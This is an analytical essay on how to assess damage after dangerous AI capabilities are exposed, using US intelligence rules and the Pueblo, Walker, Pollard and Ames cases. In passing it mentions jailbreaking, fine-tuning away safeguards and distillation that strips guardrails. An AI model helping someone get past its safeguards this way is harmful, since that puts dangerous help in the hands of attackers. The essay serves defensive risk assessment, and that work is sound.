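# Damage Assessment After the Unintended Exposure of Dangerous AI Capabilities

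## What a damage assessment is, and what it must decide about an AI model

A damage assessment is an inquiry into what changed because something escaped the people who were supposed to control it. Intelligence agencies carry one out after they catch a spy, lose equipment to an enemy or find their documents published in a newspaper. Developers of advanced AI models now face similar events. Someone may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and then be able to run and alter it at will. Someone may gain access to a model reserved for a few customers, or get around its safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules that stop it from giving dangerous help. The developer may also release a model too early. Each of these is an exposure, an event that puts a model or its dangerous abilities within reach of people who were not meant to have them.

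After an exposure, the assessor has to decide whether the hazard is higher than it would otherwise have been, and by how much. Hazard means the harm expected from a capability over some period, given who has it. The question is hard because the assessor has to estimate what the hazard would have been if the exposure had never happened.

US intelligence agencies have written rules for conducting a damage assessment. The closest equivalent for AI is incident-reporting law, which mostly covers telling the authorities that something went wrong.

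### How US intelligence agencies assess damage

The basic text is Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, a four-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies. The directive dates from June 27, 2014, according to *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

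The agencies must assess any actual or suspected unauthorized disclosure or compromise of classified national intelligence that may damage national security. They may also assess an actual or suspected loss, misuse, or unauthorized access or modification that could adversely affect national security. In both cases suspicion is enough, and the agencies don't have to show damage first. The optional category is more useful for AI because it covers unauthorized access, such as a stranger using a restricted model for a weekend without ever getting a copy of it.

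Who leads a damage assessment depends on whose material was exposed. If the material came from one agency and affects only that agency, the agency's head runs the assessment after checking with an official called the National Counterintelligence Executive that no other agency has a stake. A wider case becomes a "Community damage assessment", in which all the affected agencies take part. The Executive leads the team if the Director designates them to, and otherwise assists it. All affected parties review the draft, but only for factual accuracy.

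That official's duties have since moved to a larger body, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). Defense Daily reported its creation in December 2014, with the serving Executive as its director. NCSC's *Damage Assessments* page describes the center as conducting assessments and coordinating them across the agencies. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported a plan to reduce or close the center, but ODNI still listed a director for it on a copy of its leadership page saved in August 2026.

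Every assessment must contain ten things:

1. the intelligence that got out, including any sources, methods or activities it reveals
2. the circumstances
3. the impact, judged by classification level, amount, how long the disclosure went on, how many organizations have a stake, and the life cycle of the systems or operations involved
4. an estimate of actual or potential damage to national security
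5. any foreign involvement, and what it reveals about foreign services' methods and targets
6. the weaknesses in security, personnel or other internal functions that may have helped it happen
7. the likelihood and consequences of the material spreading further
8. areas where more damage may follow if nobody acts
9. recommendations, where appropriate, specific enough to act on
10. a summary of findings for use in future cases

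Much of this applies to AI almost unchanged. An assessor of a leaked model also needs to establish exactly what was exposed (which version, with which safeguards and tools), how long the exposure lasted, and whether the model is likely to spread further. The seventh and eighth items are valuable because they concern the future, while people tend to focus on reconstructing the past after a breach.

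However, the directive sets no scale for damage, so two teams could describe the same loss very differently. Also, none of its ten items requires a team to estimate what the adversary already had or would soon have had anyway, though a careful team may do so.

In December 2023, Congress added deadlines in section 3235a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Director must notify the congressional intelligence committees within seven days of becoming aware of a "significant" unauthorized disclosure or compromise. If the disclosure is actual rather than potential, the Director or the head of the agency it came from must also begin a damage assessment under Directive 732 within the same seven days. The section does not define "significant." The Government Publishing Office's authenticated text of April 2026 shows no amendment since enactment.

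The notice must contain an initial appraisal of the damage, along with the facts of the case and the contents of what leaked. Congress therefore receives a first judgment of the damage at about the time the assessment begins. The U.S. Code then requires a briefing within 30 days of the start of the assessment and another every 90 days until it ends, with copies of the disclosed material. The final assessment goes to the committees as soon as practicable after completion, but the section sets no deadline for completing it.

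### Four other jobs that people confuse with it

Incident response comes first and aims to stop the exposure by closing accounts, changing passwords and taking the model offline. A response team can do all of this within an hour and still not know what the intruders took before then. It can also hinder the damage assessment, for example by wiping a machine that held the only record of what happened. The assessment can also interfere with the response by exposing more information. The 2020 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) forbids staff to confirm the accuracy of classified information that has appeared in the press. It also lists the further damage an investigation would cause as one factor in deciding whether to investigate such a leak further. An AI developer similarly risks adding to the damage if it announces exactly which dangerous request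 a model answered after its safeguards were bypassed.

A criminal case is about who disclosed the information and what a prosecutor can prove. US agencies handle it under a separate directive, number 701, ODNI's *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified National Security Information*, revised in 2017, which expressly leaves damage assessments to Directive 732. Directive 732 bars assessors from unduly interfering with an investigation or prosecution. Directive 701 sorts leaks into three tiers. Those in the top tier go forward with a request for a criminal investigation, and those in the middle tier go to an internal inquiry. In the lowest tier, further investigation is unwarranted or unfeasible, usually because the information has already spread so widely. That same spread gives a damage assessor more reason to worry.

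The agencies also distinguish damage assessment from what they call an equity review, which identifies what may have been lost, who originated it and whose programs it affects. An equity review is an inventory, and ODNI states that it provides no analysis or recommendations. An AI developer that publishes a list of affected systems and accounts has produced something close to an equity review.

The evaluation a developer runs before releasing a model, to find out whether it could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen, is a forecast. Classification markings on official secrets are a close parallel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) explains that officials mark information "Top Secret" if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage", "Secret" for "serious damage" and "Confidential" for "damage".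 They decide this in advance, without knowing who might obtain the document. The same federal rules require agencies to inquire into the degree of damage after a loss. The marking does not show how much damage a loss caused, since a lost Top Secret document may never be read.

A developer's rating of its own model is likewise evidence about what the model can do under test conditions. After an exposure, the assessor has to consider the particular people who got in, the skills and tools they had, and when they got in.

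### Access, use, harm, and the comparison with the baseline

The basic facts of an exposure include separate findings about access, use and harm. Access means that someone could reach the material, use means that someone did something with it, and harm means that damage followed. Suppose a contractor's password for a restricted model appears in a chat group with fifty members. All fifty have access, but the developer's records show that only six signed in. Five wanted help with ordinary programming, and the sixth had the model search a regional hospital's software for flaws. The model found some, but nobody attacked the hospital.

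"Fifty people obtained a dangerous AI" and "no harm resulted" would both be fair headlines for this incident, but either would badly mislead readers. One person still has a list of working flaws. The US Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in its rules for press leaks, which require a notification to give the extent of circulation and the number of people known to have had access, and to appraise the damage under a separate heading.

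If criminals break into the hospital six months later, the assessor still needs evidence linking the break-in to the exposed material, because it might have had any number of other causes. A traced incident is a harmful act that investigators have linked to that material. A count of zero traced incidents is only as reliable as the tracing, and it provides almost no information where nobody was in a position to follow the material.

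The baseline is what the same people could have done over the same period without the exposure. The person who got the list of the hospital's security flaws might have found them anyway, using a public model and a free scanning tool, or by paying someone. Added capability, which researchers often call uplift or marginal risk, is whatever the exposure lets people do beyond the baseline. If that person would have needed three more weeks to produce the same list, the exposure gave them the capability three weeks sooner, which is called time gained. If they could never have produced it, the whole list counts as added capability.

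The hazard an exposure adds depends on more than the capability it adds. A bored teenager and a ransomware gang may gain the same ability from the same password, but the gang is likely to do far more harm with it. The hazard also depends on whether the hospital can repair its software before anyone attacks it. The assessor needs to judge who holds the capability, what they want and how well the likely targets can defend themselves before putting a figure on how much the exposure increased the hazard.

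The baseline for AI, meaning what people can do without any leak, changes quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the baseline is at least what people can do with the best of these. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

Because the lag is under a year, much of what a leaked closed model adds may be a head start of some months. But that lag is a general figure, and an assessor needs the lag for the particular dangerous ability at issue, which may be quite different.

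### Four kinds of AI exposure

It helps to sort exposures by how much of them anyone can reverse.

Use is hardest to trace when someone has copied the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight models, notes that no one can recall a model once its developer has published it, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a short course of further training) or jailbreaking (prompting a model in a way that defeats its safeguards). The same is true of stolen weights. The developer may have a record of the copying, such as a large transfer from a server, but it has no record of later use, because the model now runs on the holder's own machines. The assessor may therefore never learn how the copy was used. The 2026 edition of the safety report found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report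 Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

When someone uses a hosted model without authorization, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and the intruder only sends requests and receives answers. Closing the account ends the access. The servers can also log each request and reply, and these logs are the best evidence an AI damage assessor is likely to get.

Logs can record in detail what a model was asked. In early 2026, several American developers accused Chinese laboratories of mass distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries, Lawfare reported. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint advisory on these campaigns. Some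 of the traffic came through resellers that automatically obscure information about the user, according to Defense One (2026), so even with complete logs an assessor can only guess who has the answers.

Closing the account does not recover the answers. A list of software flaws stays useful until someone fixes them, and a few million answers can be used to train another model, a process called distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from the White House official Michael Kratsios that distillation can also remove guardrails. He meant guardrails for neutrality and truthfulness, so his warning does not show that a distilled copy will help with a bioweapon. An assessor would have to test the copy for that. Most of the loss in these campaigns may well be commercial, and a developer's lost revenue is not part of the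 hazard.

Bypassed safeguards are an awkward case because the person may be a paying customer who was allowed to use the model but not to get the answer it gave. If the model is hosted, the developer can block the jailbreak once it knows of it, and the logs contain the offending conversations, though someone has to be able to tell them apart from the innocent ones. If the model was downloaded, there is no log, and users who keep the old version won't get the fix. The jailbreak may also spread and work on other models. Assessors should expect bypasses because they are common. The *International AI Safety Report* cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. This figure doesn't measure whether the answers were useful.

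In a premature release, the developer itself makes the model available, either before it has finished its safety tests or while relying on safeguards that turn out not to work. How much it can take back depends on the form of the release. It can take a hosted model offline the same afternoon and still have the logs. It can't recall published weights once an outsider has downloaded them. Deleting the official page removes only one copy, though the hosting site may have a count of downloads. The espionage rules also don't cover a premature release, because Directive 732 depends throughout on the word "unauthorized" and someone in charge authorized the release. An AI developer that copied the directive's triggers word for word would have no duty to assess the damage from its own premature releases.

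### Where the comparison with espionage breaks down

A leaked AI model differs from a leaked secret because it can do work for whoever holds it. An enemy who learns where a submarine patrols still needs ships and crews to act on the knowledge, and the submarine's owner can send it somewhere else. Much of the repair work after a spy case is similar. Agencies change codes, move people and abandon methods so that what the other side learned goes out of date. The owner of a leaked model can't do this, because changing its own copy doesn't make the stolen one less capable. The remaining option is to strengthen the likely targets, for instance by fixing software before someone uses the model to attack it.

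The holder's own skill also matters less with a model than with a stolen weapon blueprint, which is most useful to a state with engineers who can read it. A model supplies part of the expertise along with the information, so people who could have done little on their own may gain the most from it. An assessor who looks only at foreign intelligence services will miss them.

Copying a model also multiplies the work it can do. A thousand running copies can do a thousand different jobs at once, day and night, for one holder or for many, whereas a thousand readers of a photocopied secret all know the same thing. The number of copies has no natural limit, but each running copy needs computing hardware, which limits how much work they can do at any one time. A damage assessor can sometimes find out how much hardware a holder has.

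## The capture of the USS Pueblo, 1968

In January 1968, the US Navy sent a small ship, the USS *Pueblo*, to the Sea of Japan to listen to North Korean and Soviet radio and radar signals. On January 23, North Korean vessels fired on it off the port of Wonsan, killed one sailor and boarded it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*, nobody had forcibly boarded a US naval vessel in peacetime since 1807. North Korea held the crew for eleven months and kept the ship, with its ten cipher machines, their manuals and keys, and about 400 documents on intercepting foreign signals.

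The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had to work out what the loss had changed. Its director, Marshall Carter, sent the other intelligence agencies a first estimate in May 1968. Carter (1969) explained in *NSA Damage Assessment Report Concerning the Loss of the USS Pueblo* that this estimate assumed the worst case because NSA did not know how much material North Korea had. NSA could not make a better estimate until the crew were released in December and a joint NSA and Navy team interviewed them in the following weeks.

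### From the inventory to the damage

NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), which covers the cipher machines and their keys, begins with what the ship was carrying. In January 1968 officials had inferred this from the ship's orders. The Navy had told the *Pueblo* to unload some of its cipher material before leaving Japan, and its rules required the crew to destroy expired keys by the middle of the following month. They assumed that the crew had done both. In the interviews they learned that the keys for November and December 1967 had still been aboard. The Navy had mailed the ship a list authorizing their destruction, but the Post Office had returned it as undeliverable.

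Anyone who had recorded the Navy's coded radio traffic in November could decode it once they had November's keys, even if those keys had since expired. The inventory in NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* therefore gives, where possible, the number of messages sent with each set of keys. The total for the two months is about 117,000. This excludes the KW-7, one of the most important machines, because the Navy could describe its traffic only as "high" or "low".

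By then it was too late to learn what many of those messages had contained. Nobody had reviewed them in January 1968 because everyone believed the crew had burned the keys. Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director, wrote in the agency's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) that much of the broadcast material no longer existed when the crew came home, so NSA could not evaluate the damage. Even the worst-case estimate of May 1968 had missed these keys, because a worst-case estimate covers only what the assessor believes was there.

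The interviewers then asked who had tried to destroy each item on the ship, with what tool and for how long. The crew reached the second KW-7 last, after the North Koreans had boarded. They couldn't find a hammer, so they threw its circuit boards against a wall. One crewman thought that all of the machine except one plug-in part could be made to work again. The crew had torn up about half of the seven maintenance manuals but burned none. North Korean interrogators later showed a crewman pages from two of the KW-7 manuals, which was good evidence that those two had survived.

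The interviews revealed much less about the keys and other papers. The sailor in charge of them said he had burned all the key lists, but others described destroying what were probably key lists some time later. Most of the men who helped him did not normally work with cipher material and couldn't say what they had burned. One description was "two long gray paperback documents". NSA therefore presumed that North Korea had every document whose destruction it could not confirm. It could confirm the destruction of only three, which the crew had tied to a toolbox and thrown overboard.

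This is a sensible rule for keys, because replacing one does far less harm than letting an enemy use it. But under this rule "captured" means "we can't rule out capture", and people can easily miss that distinction when they repeat the finding. NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the overall summary, estimated that North Korea had between 50 and 80 percent of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how much torn paper the North Koreans could piece together. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) gives only the top of the range, "up to 80 percent", and applies it to documents and equipment together.

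The last step was to estimate what each item would give its new holder. For the machines, NSA reached these judgments:

| Machine | Number aboard | What the crew described | NSA's view of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-47, an old rotor machine | 1 | Heavy damage from a sledgehammer and fire axe | Negligible, because the Soviets very probably knew the design already |
| KW-7, for teletype messages | 2 | Heavy damage to one, little to the other | No direct effect, but an immediate way to use any keys the enemy obtained |
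| KWR-37, a receiver for broadcasts to ships | 3 | Smashed circuit boards, but one cabinet almost intact | Similar to the KG-14, though reading messages also required a second secret part |
| KG-14, used with the KWR-37 | 4 | Parts knocked off the boards, but two machines in good condition overall | Would spare the Soviets years of work on the design |

In its entry for the KL-47, NSA compared the loss with the baseline, although it did not use that word. Allied forces had used thousands of these machines for more than a decade, including about 10,000 of a near-identical model in NATO countries. Soviet agents had recently tried to get its keys and rotors but had shown no interest in the machine itself. NSA concluded that the Soviets had learned little from the capture.

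NSA also considered North Korea and the Soviet Union separately. The old keys were much more dangerous if they reached the Soviet Union, because it was recording American radio traffic on a massive scale, while North Korea couldn't record enough to make use of them.

Under interrogation, the ship's repair technicians explained the machines in detail, which NSA estimated saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. The estimate assumes that North Korea would have had the machines even without the prisoners, so it covers only the gain from the interrogations, not from the capture as a whole.

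The loss of the cipher machines seemed minor to NSA compared with the loss of the intelligence documents, which revealed whose communications the United States could intercept and how well it understood them. NSA called the loss of the documents unprecedented and warned that other countries might spend the next ten years changing their methods in response.

### Why a machine without its keys seemed harmless

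A cipher machine scrambles a message according to its internal design and a key, a setting that its users change on a schedule. Operators of the KW-7 set up a plug board from a printed list, and the KWR-37 used a key card that changed daily. Two identical machines with different keys can't decrypt each other's messages. Even with a perfectly repaired KW-7, North Korea would still have needed the key that American stations were using that day.

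Designers of cipher machines assume that an enemy will eventually get hold of one. Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo* explains this as Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system's security depends on the key and not on the equipment. This is practical because a navy can replace its keys far faster than thousands of machines. The day after the capture, the Navy and other users were ordered to stop using the main systems with the keys that had been aboard, and by March 1 they had replacements for all the future keys. NSA kept the KW-7 in service in a modified form because so many units depended on it, according to an extract from Jack Cheevers' *Act of War* posted on Station HYPO.

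All of this was correct as long as nobody was stealing keys. In February 1969 NSA wrote that it was unlikely but possible that the Communist countries would have them. It added that publications from the ship described how the Navy distributed its keys, and that it expected more attempts to steal them. Even so, it rated the threat from the captured machines as "minimal", and as "zero to minimal" in the overall summary. In July Tordella put the threat to future communications at "zero", though he warned in the same memo that knowledge of American practice would "greatly facilitate" the use of keys obtained by spying. NSA had identified the danger but left it out of the ratings, which busy officials were most likely to remember.

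### The keys John Walker sold

The Soviets had been buying keys for more than a year when NSA called it unlikely that the other side would have them. The seller was John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and sold it the next month's settings for the KL-47. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) reports that Walker also delivered a key list for the KW-7 in early January 1968, a few weeks before the *Pueblo*'s capture. He later recruited two relatives and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, a fellow Navy radioman. The FBI arrested Walker on May 20, 1985, after his former wife reported him.

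NSA had no way of knowing about Walker, but its own inventory showed how many opportunities a thief would have. The Navy had distributed 1,800 copies of one worldwide KW-7 key list, and between 1,300 and 1,700 copies of the cards for each of the main fleet broadcasts. Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005) describes a 2005 master's thesis on the broadcast system by Laura Heath, an Army major. In the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), Heath concludes that far too many people had access to the keys. She also found that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying, even in theory. The absence of reports of stolen keys was therefore almost no evidence that nobody had stolen them.

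The word "unlikely" also needs a time period. Suppose, for illustration, that NSA had put the chance of a successful theft at 5 percent a year. Over the 17 years between the *Pueblo*'s capture and Walker's arrest, the chance of at least one theft would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 percent. North Korea was not going to return the machines, so the risk lasted as long as the Navy used the same designs.

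There were some warning signs. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) describes Soviet ships routinely appearing at the right place and time to watch American exercises. When anyone investigated, they usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Losses were also misattributed in the cases of the spies Jonathan Pollard and Aldrich Ames. Smith, a Navy captain, suggests that NSA may have been reluctant to suspect systems and procedures it had set up itself.

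The first assessment of the damage Walker did was also too optimistic. A month after the arrest, the head of the Navy said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Later in 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told the FBI that Walker's material had allowed the KGB to decode more than a million messages. Smith thinks many of these were months old by the time anyone read them, and that the worst damage probably came from what the Soviet Navy learned about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons.

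### Did the Soviets combine the two losses?

There is reasonable but circumstantial evidence that material from the *Pueblo* reached Moscow. USNI News cites the historian Mitchell Lerner, who found that North Korea flew almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow within two days of the capture. The KGB sent experts to Wonsan, and American intelligence detected an enormous fax transmission to Moscow. Nobody has shown publicly what was in the cargo or the fax, though the ship's equipment and manuals are the obvious guess. In 1969 NSA had no firm evidence that North Korea had shared anything, but thought it reasonable to assume that the North Koreans had or would.

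The evidence that the Soviets used Walker's keys with a machine from the ship is weaker. In Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, Solomatin, who ran the KGB's Washington station when Walker volunteered to spy, neither confirms nor denies receiving a machine. He says that having one made no difference, because Walker and Whitworth had supplied the drawings needed to build it. But he also says that another directorate handled cipher machines, so he may not have known.

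Crypto Museum reports that Heath weighed the public sources and thought it more than likely that the *Pueblo* incident was related to Walker's spying. It also cites the ship's captain, Lloyd Bucher, for the counterarguments that Walker supplied only keys that were at least two months old and that the Soviets had almost certainly already received intact KW-7s from Vietnam.

Neither argument makes the combination harmless. Old keys can still decode recorded messages, as NSA had recognized with the November and December keys. And if the Soviets already had a KW-7 from Vietnam, they could have used Walker's keys with that machine. The second argument reduces the *Pueblo*'s share of the blame, but NSA had not confirmed any of the Vietnam losses as fully as the *Pueblo*'s, which also included manuals and technicians.

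A bolder theory is that Moscow had North Korea seize the ship to get KW-7. Christensen's *Review of Act of War* traces it to a 1999 television documentary that relied on an interview with Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB officer who had managed Walker. The theory astonished the ship's crew. Kalugin knew the Walker case well, but that is weak evidence that Moscow ordered the seizure.

The Soviets probably had both a KW-7 design and keys for it, but it remains unproven that they got the design from the *Pueblo*. If they did, the capture may only have given them the design sooner, since Walker later supplied the drawings. Neither Solomatin nor Cheevers says when he supplied them.

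NSA made a mistake whatever the answer is. It rated the machines a small loss because they were useless without keys. By the same reasoning, someone assessing a stolen key list could have called that a small loss because the thief had no machine. An enemy with both could read the Navy's messages. An assessor who calls an item harmless should therefore write down what the holder would need to make it dangerous, and estimate the chance that the holder already has it or will get it while the item is still useful. If a related loss comes to light later, someone needs to reopen the first assessment.

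The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose someone copies a model's weights but lacks good software for running it as an agent that uses tools and carries out long tasks on its own. A few months later, such software leaks from one of the developer's contractors. Anyone who obtains both has a working agent. But the team assessing the weights may have assumed that the thief could do little more than chat with the model, and the team assessing the software sees no danger because the leak contains no model.

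## The spies Jonathan Pollard and Aldrich Ames

A spy copies documents and puts the originals back, so nothing is missing, and assessors have to find out what he took as well as how much harm it did. They had unusually good evidence about Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, but officials and lawyers still disagreed about how much harm he had done. The CIA saw the harm done by Aldrich Ames, one of its officers who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, years before it identified him as the cause.

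### What Pollard gave Israel

Pollard worked at the Navy's Anti-Terrorist Alert Center outside Washington, where he tracked threats in North America and the Caribbean. From June 1984 he gave Israeli officials secret documents about the Middle East. Naval intelligence became more watchful after John Walker's arrest in May 1985, and by the autumn Pollard's supervisor had noticed that he was handling a lot of material unrelated to his job. The FBI arrested him on November 21, after the Israeli embassy turned him away.

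The fullest public account is the Director of Central Intelligence's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment by a committee drawing on all the intelligence agencies. The CIA withheld most of it until an appeals panel ordered the release of scores of pages. Richelson (2012) published these pages in *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* for the National Security Archive at George Washington University.

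Pollard pleaded guilty in June 1986 and agreed to help the investigators work out what he had taken. They tested his answers with a polygraph and compared them with the government's receipts for classified documents. This produced a list of about 800 documents, most of which he had delivered in batches every other Friday. The committee estimated that he had also supplied about 1,500 messages, based on his statement that he had passed on three daily intelligence summaries for sixteen months, from mid-July 1984 until just before his arrest. He probably missed few of them, since he said his Israeli contact once complained about a single missing day.

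Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger (1987) told the sentencing court in *Weinberger Declaration* that Pollard had admitted passing enough documents to fill a space six feet by six feet by ten feet. Packed solid, that space would hold about 1.6 million sheets of paper, or some 700 for every item on the committee's list, and most of those items were daily messages. Either the list missed a great deal or the size of the space was a loose estimate.

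The committee also looked at Israel's requests. In Paris in November 1984, Joseph Yagur, the Israeli official who became Pollard's main contact, told him which subjects Israel wanted covered, in order of priority. Arab and Pakistani nuclear programs came first, followed by Arab chemical and biological weapons, Soviet air defenses, Soviet aircraft and missiles, and the deployment and readiness of Arab forces. Under the heading "What the Israelis Did Not Ask For", the committee wrote that the Israelis had never shown interest in US military plans, capabilities or equipment. They also had not asked for cipher keys, which Walker had been selling to Moscow.

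This account is reassuring, but much of it rests on Pollard's word, and the committee warned that he had a record of exaggerating. Rafael Eitan, who ran the operation, also asked Pollard in Paris for the names of Israelis who were informing for the United States, "dirt" on Israeli politicians and anything on American intelligence operations against Israel. Pollard said that Yagur stood behind Eitan shaking his head, and that Yagur later told Pollard that getting such material would end the operation. The polygraph supported Pollard's account, but Ames passed a polygraph while he was spying for Moscow.

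Israel's requests don't reliably show what it received. The committee thought Pollard himself had the most influence over what he took. Nobody had asked him for the daily summaries, but once the Israelis had seen them, they wanted them regularly.

Israel used some of the material. In mid-1985 Yagur asked for everything available on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis and on Tunisian and Libyan air defenses. Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters on October 1, and the committee concluded that Pollard's information had helped Israel plan the raid. According to Pollard, an NSA manual he supplied also allowed Israel to start trying to monitor a link between the Soviet General Staff and its military advisers in Damascus.

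### How much harm the documents did

Pollard was one of the worst spies the United States had ever caught by volume of material, and the committee found few parallels for so much in so short a time. His lawyers replied in *Defendant Jonathan J. Pollard's Second Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* that volume means nothing unless it reflects injury. They cited a man named Morison, who had supplied a magazine with a satellite photograph of a Soviet ship under construction. That one picture gave the Soviets more knowledge of American photographic intelligence than they were previously known to have. Pollard was in a position to know this because he had worked on the damage assessment in that case.

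The harm looks much smaller if it depends on the recipient's aims, because Israel was an ally and had no wish to fight the United States. Pollard's lawyers pointed out that fifteen months after his arrest, Weinberger had not named a single agent the United States had lost or a piece of equipment it had needed to move. They took the absence of countermeasures as the best sign that there had been little damage. This test is reasonable, but it only works for losses that the victim has noticed and understood, and the Navy had not done so with the losses Walker caused.

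Giving secrets to an ally can still cause harm. The United States trades intelligence with its allies for things it wants, and Israel paid Pollard at most $2,500 a month in salary, plus expenses, for material it might otherwise have had to bargain for. Richelson notes that the documents could also help Israel work out how the United States was spying on it. The committee reported that Pollard's spying had led some Arab governments to question whether American policy in the region was even-handed.

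Weinberger wrote that because the disclosures exceeded anything the United States would officially have shared, the damage "was complete the moment" Pollard handed them over. This treats access itself as harm. On this view, an assessor would have no reason to find out what Israel did with the documents afterwards, because nothing it did could increase or reduce the damage.

His more persuasive argument was that the documents might spread further, since nobody holding them outside American control was accountable to the United States for keeping them safe. Richelson adds that Soviet agents had penetrated a number of other allied governments, so the documents were not guaranteed to stay in Israel.

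Pollard's lawyers called this speculation, and said any such danger applied equally to everything the United States openly gave Israel. They were partly right, because the government had already accepted some risk with the material it shared, and that risk belongs in the baseline. But officials normally removed details that would reveal a source before they shared a document, so the added risk from Pollard's material came mainly from those details. Weinberger wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Israel was not authorized to receive any of that material unedited.

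Two honest assessors could reach very different damage estimates because neither can observe the probability that the documents will reach Moscow. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Israel's possession of the documents does 5 units of damage to the United States and Soviet possession would do another 100. An assessor who puts the probability at 2 percent would calculate an expected damage of 5 + 0.02 × 100, or 7 units, most of it from Israel's possession. An assessor who puts it at 20 percent would calculate 25 units, most of it from possible Soviet possession.

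The same is true of AI models. A university laboratory that ends up with a copy of an unreleased model may not want to hurt anyone. But its computers are probably easier to break into than the developer's, and one successful break-in is enough for a thief to steal the model.

Weinberger wrote to influence Pollard's sentence. The Defense Department's general counsel had advised him that a milder description might lead the judge to think Pollard had done little harm and to impose an "inappropriate sentence". On March 3, 1987, Weinberger wrote in his *Supplemental Declaration of Caspar W. Weinberger* that he found it difficult to conceive of "a greater harm to national security". The judge sentenced Pollard to life in prison the next day. Weinberger's claim is hard to take literally, because Walker had been arrested less than two years earlier.

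The committee's language was more careful. It wrote that Pollard had put important interests "at risk" and mentioned the "potential" for serious, long-term damage. Its overall judgment is still secret because the government blacked out the section called "The Bottom Line".

### The agents the CIA lost in 1985

Ames offered his services to the KGB in April 1985. In June he handed over documents identifying more than ten people who were secretly working for the CIA and the FBI. The Soviets began making arrests later that year. By December, six of the CIA's agents had vanished, and the Soviets eventually executed at least ten.

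The CIA soon suspected Edward Lee Howard, a former officer who defected to the Soviet Union that September. Howard had betrayed CIA operations, which made him a convincing explanation for the losses, but by the autumn the CIA realized that he could not account for all of them. Its investigators then considered careless handling of agents, a Soviet break-in at the CIA's Moscow station, a compromise of its communications and another traitor. None of these ruled out the others, and any of them might have explained part of the damage.

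The KGB encouraged the CIA's mistaken explanations for its losses. In 1987 a KGB officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, offered to sell the CIA an account of how the Soviets had caught its agents. His fake documents credited better surveillance and luck. Zhomov kept the CIA busy with false leads until 1990, when he took its money and disappeared. Whoever caused a loss has the best reason to deceive the people investigating it. An AI developer has a similar problem if an intruder was able to edit the logs.

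Ames's own finances were better evidence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he earned less than $70,000 a year but had paid cash for a $540,000 house. He may have received about $2.5 million in all for spying. Investigators noticed his spending in late 1989, but he then passed a polygraph, and the search picked up again only in 1991, when more officers joined it. In 1992 they found that his bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with Soviet officials. The FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994.

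The Senate committee asked the CIA's inspector general directly why this had taken nine years, though such requests normally go through the CIA's director. The inspector general's staff interviewed more than 300 people, including Ames, and the committee relied heavily on their report.

By then Ames had told a court that he had betrayed "virtually all" the Soviet agents he knew of who worked for the United States or other countries. His confession made it tempting to blame him for every loss since 1985.

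### What Robert Hanssen's arrest changed

Ames's spying did not explain everything, so the search for another spy continued. Investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer before the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, in February 2001. Hanssen had been selling secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979. In October 1985 he had written to the KGB to identify three of its officers as American agents. The Soviets executed two of them. Ames had already betrayed both men, at most six months before Hanssen's letter.

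Until Hanssen's arrest, Ames alone seemed responsible for these two deaths. It then emerged that Hanssen had betrayed the same two people, and either betrayal would probably have been enough to get them killed.

This complicates the usual comparison with the baseline. If Ames had never spied, Hanssen's letter would probably have exposed both men anyway, so Ames appears to have exposed them at most six months sooner. If Hanssen had never spied, the KGB would still have had their names from Ames, so Hanssen appears only to have confirmed them. Two separate assessments could therefore each find little damage, although both men are dead. An assessor should first compare what happened with a world in which neither Ames nor Hanssen spied, before asking how much each contributed.

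Two AI developers could end up in the same position if similar models were stolen from them in the same month. Each could truthfully say that the thieves would have had the other company's model anyway. Unless someone assesses the two thefts together, neither company's assessment will count the harm.

The order in which the spies were discovered also affected who was blamed. Howard was first blamed for losses that Ames had caused, and Ames was then blamed for losses in which Hanssen had a part. Because Howard and Ames were each guilty of a great deal, it was easy to believe that they were responsible for the other losses too.

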